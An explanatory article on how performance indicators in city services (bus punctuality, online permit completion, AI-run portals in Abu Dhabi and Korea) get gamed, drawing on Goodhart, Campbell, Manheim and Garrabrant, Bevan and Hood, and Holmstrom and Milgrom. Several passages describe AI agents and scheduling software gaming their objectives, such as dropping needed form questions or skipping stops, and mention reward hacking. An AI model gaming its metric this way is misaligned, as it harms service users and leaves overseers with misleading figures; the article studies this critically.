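# Gaming of performance indicators in city services: punctuality, digital completion and layered evaluation

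## City services, indicators and targets

City governments run buses, issue permits, pay benefits and answer complaints, and they manage much of this work using a few numbers, such as the share of buses that run on time or the share of online applications that people finish. Managers call these numbers key performance indicators, or KPIs. Problems start when someone's pay, contract or reputation depends on a KPI. That person can raise the number by improving the service, or in a way that leaves the service no better or makes it worse. Gaming an indicator means raising it in ways that don't serve its purpose and that nobody would choose if the indicator carried no reward. Managers and contractors have long done this. AI systems now handle part of the same work, and engineers build many of them by optimizing them to raise or lower a number.

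### Goal, indicator and target

Two examples of city services are a bus line and an online permit that lets residents park on their own street. The goal of the bus line is to get people to work, school or the clinic when they need to be there. The goal of the permit system is that everyone entitled to a permit gets one without much trouble, and that people who aren't entitled don't.

An indicator is a number that someone picks to stand for a goal, which is not itself a number. For the bus, the city might pick punctuality, roughly the share of departures close to the timetable. For the permit, it might pick the completion rate, roughly the share of started applications that reach the end. Both need far more exact definitions, and the choice of definition matters a lot. Thomas and Uminsky (2020), in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, cite a definition of KPIs as the measures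 an organisation uses to judge how well it meets its declared goals. They also insist that any such measure is only a proxy, a quantity that people track or optimise in place of the thing they care about.

A target is a level of an indicator with consequences for meeting or missing it. The bus operator must reach 90% punctuality or lose part of its fee, and the head of digital services must reach 85% completion or explain the shortfall to the council. An indicator that has appeared in annual reports for years can become a target with no change in how it is calculated, but people then have a reason to try to change the figure.

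### Why governments steer by numbers

Cities track indicators instead of goals mostly because goals are hard to observe. A location device on a bus records when it left each stop, but not whether a delay made a nurse miss the start of her shift or led a rider to give up on the line and buy a car. Similarly, a permit website logs every click but has no record of residents who never found the site.

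Politicians and voters also need to compare one year with the next and one district with another. American cities built a style of management on such comparisons. New York's police introduced CompStat to manage crime-fighting, and Baltimore applied the idea to municipal services as CitiStat. Stephen Goldsmith, a former mayor of Indianapolis, describes the meetings in Data-Smart City Solutions' *Transforming City Operations with StatGPT*. Precinct commanders or department heads presented their latest figures on large screens, and senior officials pressed them to explain why robberies were up on a particular block or restaurant inspections were down that quarter. Goldsmith credits the method with a sharp fall in New York's crime and with saving Baltimore millions on overtime. The crime claim deserves some caution, because Goldsmith is an advocate of the model, who now wants to add generative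 AI to it, and crime also fell in American cities that had no CompStat. The method's appeal is still easy to understand, since it lets a mayor review dozens of figures in a morning for services she couldn't inspect in person.

Measurable targets also make a city's contracts with private operators easier to enforce. If a contract requires 90% of departures to be within five minutes of the timetable, according to the vehicles' own location records, a judge can check the records. A requirement to "serve passengers well" gives the judge almost no basis for deciding a dispute. This pushes cities and operators towards contract terms based on whatever they can both count without arguing.

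### Goodhart, Strathern and Campbell

The best-known warning about using indicators as targets came from monetary policy. Charles Goodhart, a British economist, wrote in a 1975 article on the United Kingdom's experience that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". Thomas and Uminsky recount that in the early 1970s central banks in several countries looked for monetary quantities with a stable relationship to inflation and adopted them as targets, but in most cases the relationship broke down.

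Goodhart's sentence is about a relationship between two quantities, which on the bus line are punctuality and people getting where they are going. As long as nobody's pay depends on punctuality, a line with good figures is probably a decent line, because the things that make buses late (too few drivers, bad roads, breakdowns) also make the service bad. Once pay depends on it, the operator has reason to look for ways to be punctual that have nothing to do with drivers or roads, and the city learns less from a good figure than it used to.

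Most people now quote Goodhart's law in the words of the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who wrote in a 1997 paper on audit in British universities, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." She was adapting a line by Keith Hoskin, who had written on the history of accountability the year before. Her example was the upper second-class degree, which distinguishes less between students the more everyone expects them to get one. This can happen without anyone cheating. Her version drops Goodhart's "tend to" and, taken literally, is too strong, because a measure can lose some of its value when it becomes a target and still be worth having. Later writers have split the law into several mechanisms by which measures fail in different ways.

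The American psychologist Donald Campbell came closest to the subject of city services, because he was writing about how to evaluate government social programmes. Versions of his law date back to 1969. He argued that the more a government uses a quantitative social indicator for decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more likely it is to distort the process it is meant to monitor. Goodhart's law leaves out this distortion of the process. Police who are judged by the share of crimes they solve may misreport that share, and they may also change how they police. The change in service is the worse problem for a city, since an auditor can correct a false figure later but can't undo a year of bad service.

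### Who or what does the optimising

Optimising an indicator means choosing the available actions that raise it most for the resources they use. The optimiser is whoever or whatever makes that choice, and the kind of optimiser a city has makes a difference.

A transport manager who must report punctuality every month will send supervisors to the lines just under the target and leave alone those far below or safely above it. But the indicator is one of several pressures on her, because she also rides the bus sometimes, reads the complaints and has some professional pride.

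Penalty clauses can make it cheaper for a contractor to change the timetable than to improve the service. Suppose, with invented figures, that an operator has 86% punctuality against a target of 90% and loses €20,000 a month for each missing point, or €80,000 in total. Extra buses and drivers would close the gap for €100,000 a month, which is more than the penalty. Adding a few minutes to every trip in the timetable would close it for €5,000. A contractor who considered only money would change the timetable, leaving passengers with a slower bus that runs on time. Most contractors care about more than this month's deductions, such as winning the next contract, but the clause itself gives them a financial reason to change the timetable.

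A scheduling algorithm is guided only by the measure it is trained to optimize. Engineers define a cost function, J(θ), where θ stands for the system's adjustable parameters, and training searches for the θ that makes J small. For the bus line, J might be the share of departures that would have run late on a sample of past days. If J does not include crowding, a schedule with crowded buses scores the same as an equally punctual one with half-empty buses. Even if the engineers care about crowding, this has no effect on the schedule unless they write it into J or constrain the schedule in some other way. Thomas and Uminsky argue that Goodhart's law applies with special force to machine learning because the measure used in training is the target by definition.

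An AI agent is a system, today usually built on a language model, that plans and carries out a series of steps with software tools. A city could connect one to the permit website and instruct it to get completion up to 90%. The agent might shorten a confusing form or remind people of a missing document. It might also remove a question that officials need the answer to, or count applications only once they reach page three. Because the instruction specifies only the number, the agent may use methods that no official thought to forbid.

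People use "AI" for many kinds of software, so it helps to ask which kind a given office runs. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) sorts government systems into hand-coded, glass-box, black-box, general-purpose and agentic ones. In a hand-coded system, such as a rule-based benefits calculator, people wrote every decision rule. The program optimises nothing by itself, so if its rules favour an indicator over the goal, an official or programmer made that choice, and an auditor can find it in the code.

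### AI already at work, and the numbers its sponsors report

Abu Dhabi has gone further than most. Its Tamm app offers permits, fines, housing, health and police services in one place, and Al Shouk (2025) put its use at more than 12.7 million transactions a year. In its review of 2025, the Department of Government Enablement (2026), which runs Tamm, counted 3.8 million users and announced AutoGov, a feature that handles licence renewals and other recurring needs without a request. Tamm 4.0 also automates routine rule-based decisions such as approvals, according to Gulf News' *GITEX 2025*. Gulf News' *Unified platform drives instant services, high satisfaction and major cost savings* has a fuller set of the department's figures, up to mid-2026, and Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi government service costs fall by 30% as satisfaction hits 92%* (2026) has a few more that the department's chairman gave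 in October.

In South Korea's case, which is national, the interior ministry began a pilot of AI Government24 on 9 March 2026. People tell the government's service portal what they need in everyday language ("I've moved house"), and it recommends services and links to the application. The ministry presented its figures at a briefing on 30 June, covered by ZDNet Korea (한, 2026, *말로 민원 신청하고 서류 발급까지…행안부, 'AI정부24' 연말 고도화*) and Newspim (김, *주민등록등본 등 AI로 신청부터 발급까지...연말부터 '대화형 민원서류 발급' 도입*).

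Some of these numbers measure activity, meaning what the service or its users did, and others measure results, meaning what people got out of it. Governments mix the two. The Korean Ministry of the Interior and Safety's annual plan, *2026년 행정안전부(경찰청·소방청) 업무보고* (2026), counts 138 of 166 instructions (83%) as completed. For an instruction to prevent holiday-season accidents, it lists 439 additional water-safety staff, which is a measure of activity. The number of accidents would measure the result.

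| Reported figure | Source | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 28.48 million users and 30.46 million queries, AI Government24 | 한 | Activity |
| 11.58 million applications from 21.1 million recommendations (54.9%) | 김 | Activity, one step nearer a result |
| 18.7% of users left while waiting for an answer | 한 | A result, and a bad one |
| 55.5 million Tamm transactions registered, about 98% of them digital | Gulf News | Activity |
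| 46 million Tamm transactions completed, 35 million of them at once | Gulf News | Partly a result: speed, whatever the decision |
| 95% of Tamm requests resolved through AI | Department of Government Enablement | A result only if "resolved" means that the person got what they needed |
| 36 million visits to offices avoided a year | Department of Government Enablement | A result, by estimate |
| Satisfaction up from 78% to 92%, 2022 to 2025 | Khaleej Times | A result, as users see it |
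| Delivery costs down by more than 30% over the same years | Khaleej Times | A result for the treasury |

The 98% reported for Tamm is the share of transactions made through digital channels, not the share completed. About 83% of the 55.5 million registered transactions were completed. The other 9.5 million may be pending, refused or abandoned, and the published totals do not separate these. The totals are probably cumulative, because Gulf News reports the 55.5 million for the first half of 2026 but also gives a rate of just over 18 million completed transactions a year. The department credits AI with resolving 95% of requests, but the mid-2026 figures class only 187,400 transactions, about a third of one percent, as AI-assisted. Both figures can be true if most "requests" are questions typed into a chat window, but the 95% does not mean that AI decides nearly every case.

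The figure for avoided visits depends on a guess about what people would otherwise have done. By mid-2026 it had grown to more than 45 million a year, or about two and a half visits saved for every completed transaction. That ratio is possible, since some paper procedures did need several visits, but most of the figure comes from the assumption. The cost figure looks more reliable, though its link to AI is weak. The chairman credited AI with the saving, but by his own account most of it came in the first of the three years, well before AutoGov or Tamm 4.0.

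Of the indicators on the list, satisfaction comes closest to measuring a result, but it still depends on how the question is worded. In the mid-2026 figures, Tamm's AI assistant has a satisfaction rate of 93.96%, while its ratings are 78.3% positive and 21.7% negative.

Without the old search's rate for comparison, the Korean pilot's 54.9% doesn't show how much the AI helped people get to the right service. In the pilot, 93% of queries were keyword searches, mostly the name of a procedure. Someone who types the name of a certificate has usually decided to apply for it already, and would probably have done so with the old search too. The figure also doesn't account for services the system failed to recommend. For Dong-Ilbo's *이사할 때 필요한 서류 알려줘” 정부24, AI로 얼마나 편해졌을까* (2026), a reporter asked the pilot about childbirth paperwork in Seoul's Mapo district. It offered two services and left out national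 benefits such as the parental allowance, but a new parent who applied for one of the two would still count as a success.

A smaller Korean project, in the city of Bucheon, used AI phone calls to tell vulnerable residents about welfare programmes. Smart City Korea (2026) reports the outcome as a rise in welfare applications, a measure closer to the project's goal than the number of calls, which would have been easier to count. But not every application leads to a payment, and if a city set a target for applications, human or AI callers would soon encourage people to apply for benefits they cannot get.

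The 18.7% figure, though unflattering, may be the most useful number in either government's announcements. The ministry broke it down and found that people seeking a specific document, such as a seal certificate or a land record, often gave up if the answer took more than six seconds, while people looking for benefits waited longer. It now plans to speed up answers for people seeking documents. From the end of the year, it also intends to let people obtain common documents through conversation and an identity check, without filling in a form.

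## Ways an indicator comes apart from its goal

Goodhart's law describes how the link between an indicator and its goal breaks under pressure, but it doesn't specify the mechanism. A city needs to know the mechanism because a remedy for one may not work for another. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguish four. In their model, a regulator wants some goal G but can't observe it, so it observes a measure M instead and accepts only states of the system in which M is at least a chosen threshold c. A city does this when it accepts only depots, bids or timetables that meet a punctuality threshold.

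### Luck and extremes

Regressional Goodhart is the simplest mechanism. Selecting for a proxy also selects for the difference between the proxy and the goal. In the basic model, M = G + noise, where M is the proxy and G is the goal, so a very high M usually reflects both a high G and noise that raised M.

Suppose a city compares its twenty bus depots and gives a prize to the most punctual, which reached 93% against an average of 85%. The winner is probably well run. It probably also had a good year, with few roadworks on its routes and no flu among its drivers. If real differences and luck both follow a normal distribution, the best estimate of the winner's underlying level is

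E[G | M] = m + (σ_G² / (σ_G² + σ_N²)) × (M − m)

where m is the average, σ_G² the variance of the real differences between depots and σ_N² the variance of luck. With equal variances the estimate lies halfway between the average and the score, at 89%. Next year the depot will probably score about 89% with no change in how anyone runs it, and somebody at city hall will conclude that the prize made it complacent.

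Manheim and Garrabrant hold that this effect "cannot be avoided" with an inexact measure. It is also fairly harmless. The 93% depot is still likely to be better than one picked at random, and averaging over several years removes much of the luck. If the difference has a lasting cause, such as routes through quiet suburbs, averaging doesn't help, and the city has to compare depots with similar routes.

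Extremal Goodhart can do more damage. At extreme values of the proxy, conditions may be so different from ordinary ones that its old relationship with the goal no longer holds. For example, planning software might generate several thousand timetables for one route, and the city might pick the one with the highest simulated punctuality. In past years punctuality on the route ranged from 75% to 90%, and higher punctuality went with better service, but the software can generate timetables that fall outside that range. If 90% of runs take 35 minutes or less and 99% take 48 minutes or less, then with a tolerance of five minutes, a 30-minute timetable gives 90% punctuality and a 43-minute timetable gives 99%. The slower timetable makes nine more runs in every hundred count as on time. But a bus that could finish in 30 minutes now has to wait at stops along the way, because leaving early also counts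 against it, and its passengers spend 13 more minutes on board.

Manheim and Garrabrant give two reasons why an indicator can mislead at extreme values. The planners may have used too simple a model, such as a straight line fitted to ordinary days, which was close enough between 75% and 90% but wrong beyond that range. Or the relationship may change at some boundary. The paper's example is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. On the bus route, the boundary might be the point where an operator has fixed every breakdown it can prevent, and only slack in the timetable will absorb the accidents and road closures that remain. A better model solves the first problem, but the second requires evidence from beyond the boundary, which even a perfect description of ordinary days won't contain.

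Neither mechanism requires anyone to exploit the indicator. *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks*, a forum essay, classes both as mistakes of over-optimisation and argues that people should be able to avoid them, though it grants that the regressional kind is inevitable when someone optimises without constraints. In the timetable example, a simple constraint would be that no scheduled trip may take longer than 35 minutes.

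### Mistaken causes and rival aims

Causal Goodhart arises when the regulator changes the system, rather than just choosing among depots as they are, and the change breaks the relationship that made the indicator informative.

Suppose 89% of residents who apply for a parking permit online finish the application, against 82% of those who apply at the counter. The city concludes that online is better, adopts the share of applications made online as an indicator, and closes the counter, which raises the share to 100%. But people with simple cases had mostly applied online, while people with a company car or two addresses had mostly gone to the counter, where a clerk could help them. Their cases are no simpler online, so closing the counter may not help more residents finish.

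In an invented example, 700 of 1,000 applicants have simple cases, and 95% of them finish whether they apply online or at the counter. Of the 300 with complicated cases, half finish if they apply online and three-quarters finish if they apply at the counter. Before the change, 600 simple and 100 complicated cases go online, the rest go to the counter, and 865 people finish. After the change, everyone applies online and 815 finish. The online share rises from 70% to 100%, but 50 people who would have finished with a clerk's help drop out.

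Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish three forms of causal failure by where the regulator intervenes:

- The regulator may set the metric directly and leave everything else alone, which they call metric manipulation. Closing the counter comes close to this. Their own example is a teacher who alters grades.
- The regulator may intervene on something that lies between the goal and the metric. Bad service produces complaints, and complaints reach the city through a phone line. If the city makes the line hard to get through to, the complaint count falls whatever the service is like.
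- The regulator may act on a shared cause. Congestion makes buses late and also makes journeys long, so a bus lane improves both. Afterwards, differences in punctuality between lines reveal less about journey times, because the cause that moved the two together has gone.

In the bus-lane case, the indicator becomes less informative while the service improves, so a weakened correlation is not evidence of gaming, or even of harm. But an intervention can also make things much worse. In *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, Manheim (2020) imagines a teacher who notices that students who ask questions learn more, and so makes the number of questions part of the grade. The students then ask questions that disrupt the lesson.

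In adversarial Goodhart, another party with its own aims causes the indicator to stop tracking the goal. Sometimes the regulator has offered no reward, and the other party only knows which measure the regulator will use. For example, a bus operator might earn a fee for every hour a bus is in service. The city asks it to propose ten timetables and will adopt the most punctual. Adding slack to a timetable raises both punctuality and paid hours. If the operator proposes only timetables whose extra punctuality comes from slack, the city will pick the one that pays the operator most.

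Manheim and Garrabrant use the term "cobra effect" for cases where the regulator does add a reward. The name comes from a story, possibly untrue, that British officials in India paid for dead cobras and people began to breed them. In their notation, the agent's new goal is its old goal plus the regulator's metric. For example, a contractor that wants profit also wants punctual departures once it gets a bonus for buses that leave the terminus on time. It can keep a spare bus and driver at the terminus so that every departure is punctual, and let the buses bunch up further along the line. Punctual departures used to be a fair sign of how the whole line was running, because nobody kept a spare bus at the terminus just to improve the figure, so the city had never seen what effect that would have on the metric.

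*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a reply to the online post in which Garrabrant first set out the four types, objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be of much use and that, unlike the other types, it depends on there being an agent. It adds that the regressional effect doesn't seem to be what Goodhart was talking about. In *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions*, Mateusz proposes a different way to sort the causes. The complaint about the adversarial type is partly right. As Manheim and Garrabrant say, an adversary works through the other three mechanisms. For example, the operator with the padded timetables pushes the city towards an extreme, and the contractor with the spare bus changes a cause. The adversarial label identifies who broke the link between indicator and goal. This is still useful for a city to know, because it can correct a model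 by itself but needs a contract or a regulation to deal with a contractor.

The cases above assume that the city has a clear goal, but Manheim adds the case in which the goal is unclear or includes conflicting aims. In the permit system, removing the check on where applicants live would raise completion and help entitled residents, but it would also let people who aren't entitled get permits. The council has to decide how many wrongly issued permits are acceptable to spare one entitled resident the trouble before it chooses an indicator, because no indicator can determine that.

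### Ratchets, thresholds and distorted output

Researchers in public administration began by studying what managers did under targets. Hood (2006), in *Gaming in targetworld*, used documents and interviews with senior British officials to ask whether the targets Tony Blair's government introduced in 1998 had reproduced the habits of Soviet planning. He concluded that all three classic types of gaming had occurred: ratchet effects, threshold effects and output distortion. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What’s Measured Is What Matters*, looked for the same types in England's National Health Service. From 2001, the government published star ratings for each local health organisation, or trust, and managers with poor figures risked dismissal.

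A ratchet effect occurs when officials base next year's target on this year's result. A bus operator that could reach 94% against a target of 90% has good reason to stop at 91%, since 94% would become the new minimum. Bevan and Hood cite the economist Alec Nove, who said that a wise Soviet factory director exceeded the plan by 5% and never by 25%. Managers can also negotiate for a target they know is easy. Ratchet gaming is unusual because the manager holds the indicator down, at least for now, so an analyst who looks only for suspiciously good figures will miss it.

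A pass mark produces threshold effects. People below it try to reach it, people well above it can let their performance slip, and results cluster near it. English ambulance services had to reach 75% of immediately life-threatening calls within eight minutes. Bevan and Hood infer from the pattern of results that services aimed to meet the 75% target but not to exceed it. There were also strong allegations that some services met the target by moving ambulance depots from the countryside into towns, which would have left rural patients waiting longer.

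A punctuality target can also lead a bus controller to help the passengers who need it less. One evening, a controller has one spare driver and two buses behind schedule, one by four minutes and the other by twelve. If buses count as punctual up to five minutes late, sending the driver to the first bus may keep it within the limit. The second already counts as late, and further delay won't change the score, so it gets no help even though its passengers need it more.

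Ratchet and threshold effects are hard to prevent together. If each operator's target is based on its own past results, there is no common threshold for operators to cluster around, but each has a reason to hold back so that its next target stays low. A single target for all operators removes that reason but brings back the common threshold. Bevan and Hood make this point about central planners, and it applies equally to a city with several bus contractors.

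Output distortion means reaching a target at the expense of something important that nobody measures. In the worst case in the paper, a hospital eye department met its waiting-time target for new patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which the target didn't cover. According to a parliamentary committee, 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result, and that figure is probably too low. Emergency departments had to see patients within four hours, and some kept them waiting in ambulances outside until staff were confident of meeting the limit, so those ambulances could not answer other calls. Family doctors had a target of seeing patients within 48 hours, and in many places patients could no longer book further ahead than that.

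These cases prove that distortion happened, but they are much weaker evidence of how often. Nobody audited the English figures systematically, and most of the evidence surfaced through individual inquiries. In the studies that Bevan and Hood quote, between 7% and 33% of organisations appeared to be gaming. The range is wide partly because the studies covered different targets, so it can't serve as an estimate for hospitals in general, let alone for bus companies.

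### Four ways to reach 90%

Some managers report false numbers. Health inspectors found that a third of ambulance services had "corrected" their response times. A chart of accurate response times should fall unevenly beyond its peak, with no special feature at eight minutes. The corrected records had a spike at eight minutes and few responses just after it, which strongly suggests that someone had changed times of eight to nine minutes to eight minutes or less. The National Audit Office, which audits central government, found that nine hospital trusts had wrongly adjusted their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records. Some of the adjustments looked deliberate, while others came from junior staff following an incorrect but established procedure.

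Bevan and Hood count manipulated data as a form of gaming. Separating the two is useful in practice because a false figure usually conflicts with some other record, while a gamed figure can be accurate. The distinction is not always clear. Some hospitals that had to move emergency patients from a trolley to a bed within 12 hours put trolleys in hallways and counted them as beds. Whether this was false reporting depends on the official definition of a bed.

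Senior managers can't tell from the headline figure alone whether a service is performing well. Bevan and Hood list four situations that look the same once an organisation reports that it has met its target: all is well, unmeasured work has suffered, staff have met the target in a way that defeats its purpose, or someone has concealed a failure to meet it. A hypothetical bus operator could report 90% punctuality in any of these situations.

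| What the operator does | Kind of response | Effect on passengers | What a check of the logs finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaces worn parts before they fail | Honest improvement | Fewer breakdowns | Accurate times |
| Moves mechanics from wheelchair ramps to engines | Shifted effort | Fewer breakdowns, more broken ramps | Accurate times |
| Sends late buses past people waiting at stops | Gaming, in most cases | A punctual bus that leaves some of them behind | Accurate times, with stops missing |
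| Changes "six minutes late" to "five" | False reporting | None | Times that conflict with the location data |

Shifted effort is the hardest of these to judge. Bevan and Hood's definition of gaming includes letting performance fall where no target applies, so it would cover the ramps. But targets are also meant to shift effort. A council that sets one for punctuality wants people to spend more time on punctuality, which leaves less time for other work. Few people would object if the mechanics had taken that time from repainting buses. But passengers in wheelchairs can't travel without the ramps, and the council never agreed to give them up. A theorem describes what happens to attributes that a fixed list omits, but whether a given shift was acceptable depends on what the council valued.

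### The test, tried on a bus that skips stops

An action is gaming if it doesn't serve the goal and nobody would choose it if the indicator carried no reward. The second condition isn't enough on its own. An operator may replace worn parts only because of the bonus, but those repairs serve the goal, so the target is working as intended. The second condition works best when applied to someone who wants passengers to get where they are going and whose pay doesn't depend on the indicator, since a contractor interested only in money might do very little without a reward.

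Suppose a controller tells the driver of a late bus to skip the next few stops, which saves three minutes. Eight people are waiting at those stops. None of the 40 passengers on board wants to get off there, so together they save 40 × 3 = 120 minutes.

If another bus is two minutes behind, the eight people lose 16 minutes in total. A controller with no punctuality target might well give the same order, because it spaces the buses out and also helps people further along the line. In that case the punctuality figure improves without gaming. If the next bus comes in half an hour, the eight people lose 240 minutes, twice what the others gain. A controller who cared about passengers and had no target to meet would tell the driver to stop, so skipping the stops is gaming. If the next bus comes in fifteen minutes, the loss and the gain are both 120 minutes, and whether skipping the stops is gaming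 depends on things this calculation leaves out, such as rain, missed connections, and the fact that most people mind waiting at a stop more than sitting on a bus.

The same order to skip stops can be good management at rush hour and gaming at ten at night. A rule against skipping stops would prohibit both. A better rule might record every skipped stop as late, so that the order could be justified only by its benefit to passengers. The choice of what to count also matters on railways, for instance in how Deutsche Bahn, Germany's national railway, treats cancelled trains.

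The city can't observe what a controller would have done without the target, but it can look for indirect evidence. It can compare the months before the target with the months after, or lines inside the scheme with lines outside it. It can also plot skipped stops against lateness. If controllers are thinking about passengers, skipping should depend on how full the bus is and how close the next one is. A sudden jump in skipping among buses that are just over the tolerance, and could get back under it, suggests that the target is influencing decisions, as the spike at eight minutes did for the ambulances. This evidence shows only that the target changed what people did. The city still needs a calculation like the one above to tell whether passengers lost by it.

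### Where intent matters

When a controller has a bus skip stops to stay on time, passengers are left behind and the punctuality indicator becomes a worse guide to the service, whether the controller wanted a bonus or was sincerely mistaken. Sincere mistakes are common. Manheim describes managers who forget that a measure is an imperfect proxy and treat it as the goal itself. A controller who believes that a punctual bus is a good bus might skip stops even without a bonus. A test based on motive would not count this as gaming, even though it harms passengers in the same way.

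It can also be hard to say whose intent is at issue. Radnor (2008), in *Muddled, massaging, manœuvring or manipulated?*, treats gaming as often occurring at the level of the organisation. One department sets the tolerance, another writes the bonus scheme, and a third trains the controllers. As a result, buses don't stop, although no one person decided that they shouldn't.

Intent matters for blame and penalties, and for guessing how providers will respond to a rule change. Bevan and Hood sort service providers into four types. "Saints" report their own failures, while "honest triers" neither volunteer nor disguise theirs. "Reactive gamers" share the broad goals but will game the system when they have reason and opportunity. "Rational maniacs" don't share the goals and manipulate data to hide what they are doing. If the city closes a loophole, an honest trier who had stumbled into it will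 stop using it, while a reactive gamer will look for another. The mix can also change over time, because some honest organisations start gaming when they see that honesty puts them at a disadvantage under a target. Bevan and Hood judged that the English star ratings led more organisations to game, though they couldn't measure the shift without a systematic audit.

Software can skip stops without any intent. Suppose a city directs its buses with a program that engineers have trained to minimise late arrivals. If passing a few stops reduces late arrivals, the program will learn to do it, both at rush hour and at ten at night, because its objective function doesn't count the people left waiting. Experiments on reward hacking, in which an AI system scores well in a way its designers didn't intend, have produced many similar examples. It would be odd to call the program dishonest, and a stretch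 to call it an adversary in Manheim and Garrabrant's sense if its only goal is the one the engineers gave it. It behaves more like the timetable search that ended up at 43 minutes.

The counterfactual test is easier to run on such a program than on a person. Engineers can replace punctuality in the cost function with an estimate of total passenger delay, retrain the program and replay the same evening. If the new version still skips the stop, skipping it probably served passengers, as far as the estimate can be trusted. If the new version stops, the old one was raising the punctuality figure in a way that left passengers worse off.

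The effect doesn't depend on a motive, so designers can also look for it before anyone has one. Manheim recommends "pre-gaming", in which designers work out how they would game a metric themselves before adopting it. For the bus line, two experienced controllers would probably identify the skipped stops, the spare bus at the terminus and the slow timetable in an hour.

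## Why a fixed set of indicators leaves something out

A city could close every loophole its controllers thought of and still have a problem, because any list of indicators is shorter than the list of things people want from a service. The argument that a fixed list eventually does harm has three premises:

- The goal has more attributes than the indicators cover. Passengers want a punctual bus, but they also want it to stop for them and to get them home safely.
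- The attributes compete for limited resources, such as money, drivers and minutes in the timetable.
- The optimiser gives no weight to anything the indicators leave out.

If all three conditions hold, an operator can keep raising its score by moving resources from attributes that don't count toward the score to ones that do, until there are none left to move. This can happen even when the operator is honest and the indicators are well chosen. Whether the city ends up worse off depends on how much of the neglected attributes it loses and how much it valued them.

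### Nine units to divide

Suppose a bus operator has nine units of resources to divide among punctuality (a), stops served (b) and safety margin (c). Zero units means the minimum that the law and the contract require. The service is worth √a + √b + √c to the city, so the first unit allocated to anything is worth more than the ninth. The operator initially divides the units (1, 4, 4). Then the city begins to pay for punctuality alone, and the operator moves units to punctuality, taking them equally from the other two.

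| Punctuality | Stops served | Safety margin | Value of the service |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 5.00 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 5.20 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 5.06 |
| 7 | 1 | 1 | 4.65 |
| 9 | 0 | 0 | 3.00 |

Punctuality rises at every step. The value also rises at first, because the old service had neglected punctuality, but it peaks at (3, 3, 3) and falls below its starting level once punctuality passes about 5.4 units. A council that looked only at punctuality would see steady improvement even while the value was falling.

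Adding a second indicator recovers only part of the loss. If the city also measures stops served and pays for √a + √b, the operator splits its resources evenly between the two indicators and puts none into safety. The result, (4.5, 4.5, 0), is worth 4.24, which is more than 3.00 but less than the service was worth before the city measured anything.

With k of the three attributes on the list, the service ends up worth 3√k, so only the complete list improves on the starting value. Longer lists help. In a service with ten attributes and the same kind of value function, a list of eight would deliver about 89% of the best possible value. But the square roots limit how much any one attribute can matter, so the 89% figure would be misleading if one of the two missing attributes were critical, such as the condition of the brakes.

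### Paying for what the city can count

Economists reached a similar conclusion by studying pay. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models a principal, such as a city, that hires an agent who divides effort among several tasks. The principal can't see the effort, only noisy signs of it, and pays a wage w = αx + β, where x is the measured result, α the bonus per unit and β a fixed sum. The agent chooses how much effort to put into each task to get the most pay after subtracting the personal cost of working and a discount for uncertain income. The principal sets α knowing that the agent will respond like this.

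When an agent has only one task, a bonus makes the agent work harder, and the main argument against a large bonus is that it exposes the agent to bad luck. If there are several tasks, the bonus also affects how the agent divides attention among them. Holmstrom and Milgrom discuss the American dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Critics expected teachers to stop encouraging curiosity, creative thinking and good writing and to concentrate on the basic skills that standardised tests cover.

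In the model's starkest result, a home renovation contractor can spend effort on finishing on time, which the client can measure, or on courtesy and attention to detail, which the client can't. The job is worthless without some attention to detail. The contractor finds an hour on either task equally demanding and will willingly do a certain amount of work for a fixed wage. Any bonus for punctual completion, however small, then moves all of the contractor's effort to speed, since careful work earns nothing extra. With a fixed wage, the contractor doesn't mind how the hours are split and follows the client's wishes. The client therefore does best to offer no bonus, even if the contractor doesn't mind risk.

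No real builder abandons all care for the sake of one euro. The conclusion is this extreme because the model makes the two kinds of effort perfect substitutes. Holmstrom and Milgrom also give a more general formula for two tasks, of which the principal can measure only the first. If the measure is exact, the best bonus is

α = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

where B₁ and B₂ are what a little more effort on each task is worth to the principal, C₁₂ is how much extra work on one task raises the cost of extra work on the other, and C₂₂ is how quickly extra work on the unmeasured task becomes more costly by itself. Let B₁ be 10 and B₂ be 8. If the tasks don't affect each other, the bonus should be 10. If they compete, with a ratio of 0.5, it should be 6. Noise in the measure, combined with a dislike of risk, pushes the bonus closer to zero. So a city shouldn't set the bonus for punctuality by looking only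 at how well it measures punctuality. It also has to ask what else the operator does with the same drivers, and how badly it measures that.

Besides offering a smaller bonus, the principal in the model can put the easily measured tasks in one job and the others in another, then pay a strong bonus only in the first. A city might hire one firm to drive the buses and another, for a flat fee, to help passengers at the main stations. This works only where the tasks can be separated, and deciding whether to wait for a passenger running to the stop is always part of the driver's job.

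The effect of a punctuality bonus also depends on who owns the buses. An operator that drives the city's buses has little reason to limit wear on the gearboxes, whereas one that owns its buses pays for the damage. Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that strong bonuses suit agents who own the assets they use and that fixed pay suits those who don't. They point to American fast-food chains, where franchisees kept at least 90% of extra sales while managers of nearly identical company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit incentive pay. This pattern fits the model but doesn't rule out other explanations.

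### The theorem on omitted attributes

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) leave out wages, noise and the cost of effort, and consider a robot that maximises whatever objective a human gives it. The human cares about L attributes of the world, and their utility U rises with each one. A state of the world s is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0. C also rises with every attribute, so increasing one leaves less room to increase the others. Each attribute has a minimum value. The human gives the robot a proxy that depends on only J of the L attributes, where J < L, and rises with each of those J. The robot then moves through feasible states until the proxy is as high as possible.

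If this process settles, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. A bus operator that still serves more stops than the minimum could raise its score by cutting stops slightly and putting the savings into punctuality, so it would not yet have settled. This is how the nine units end up at (9, 0, 0).

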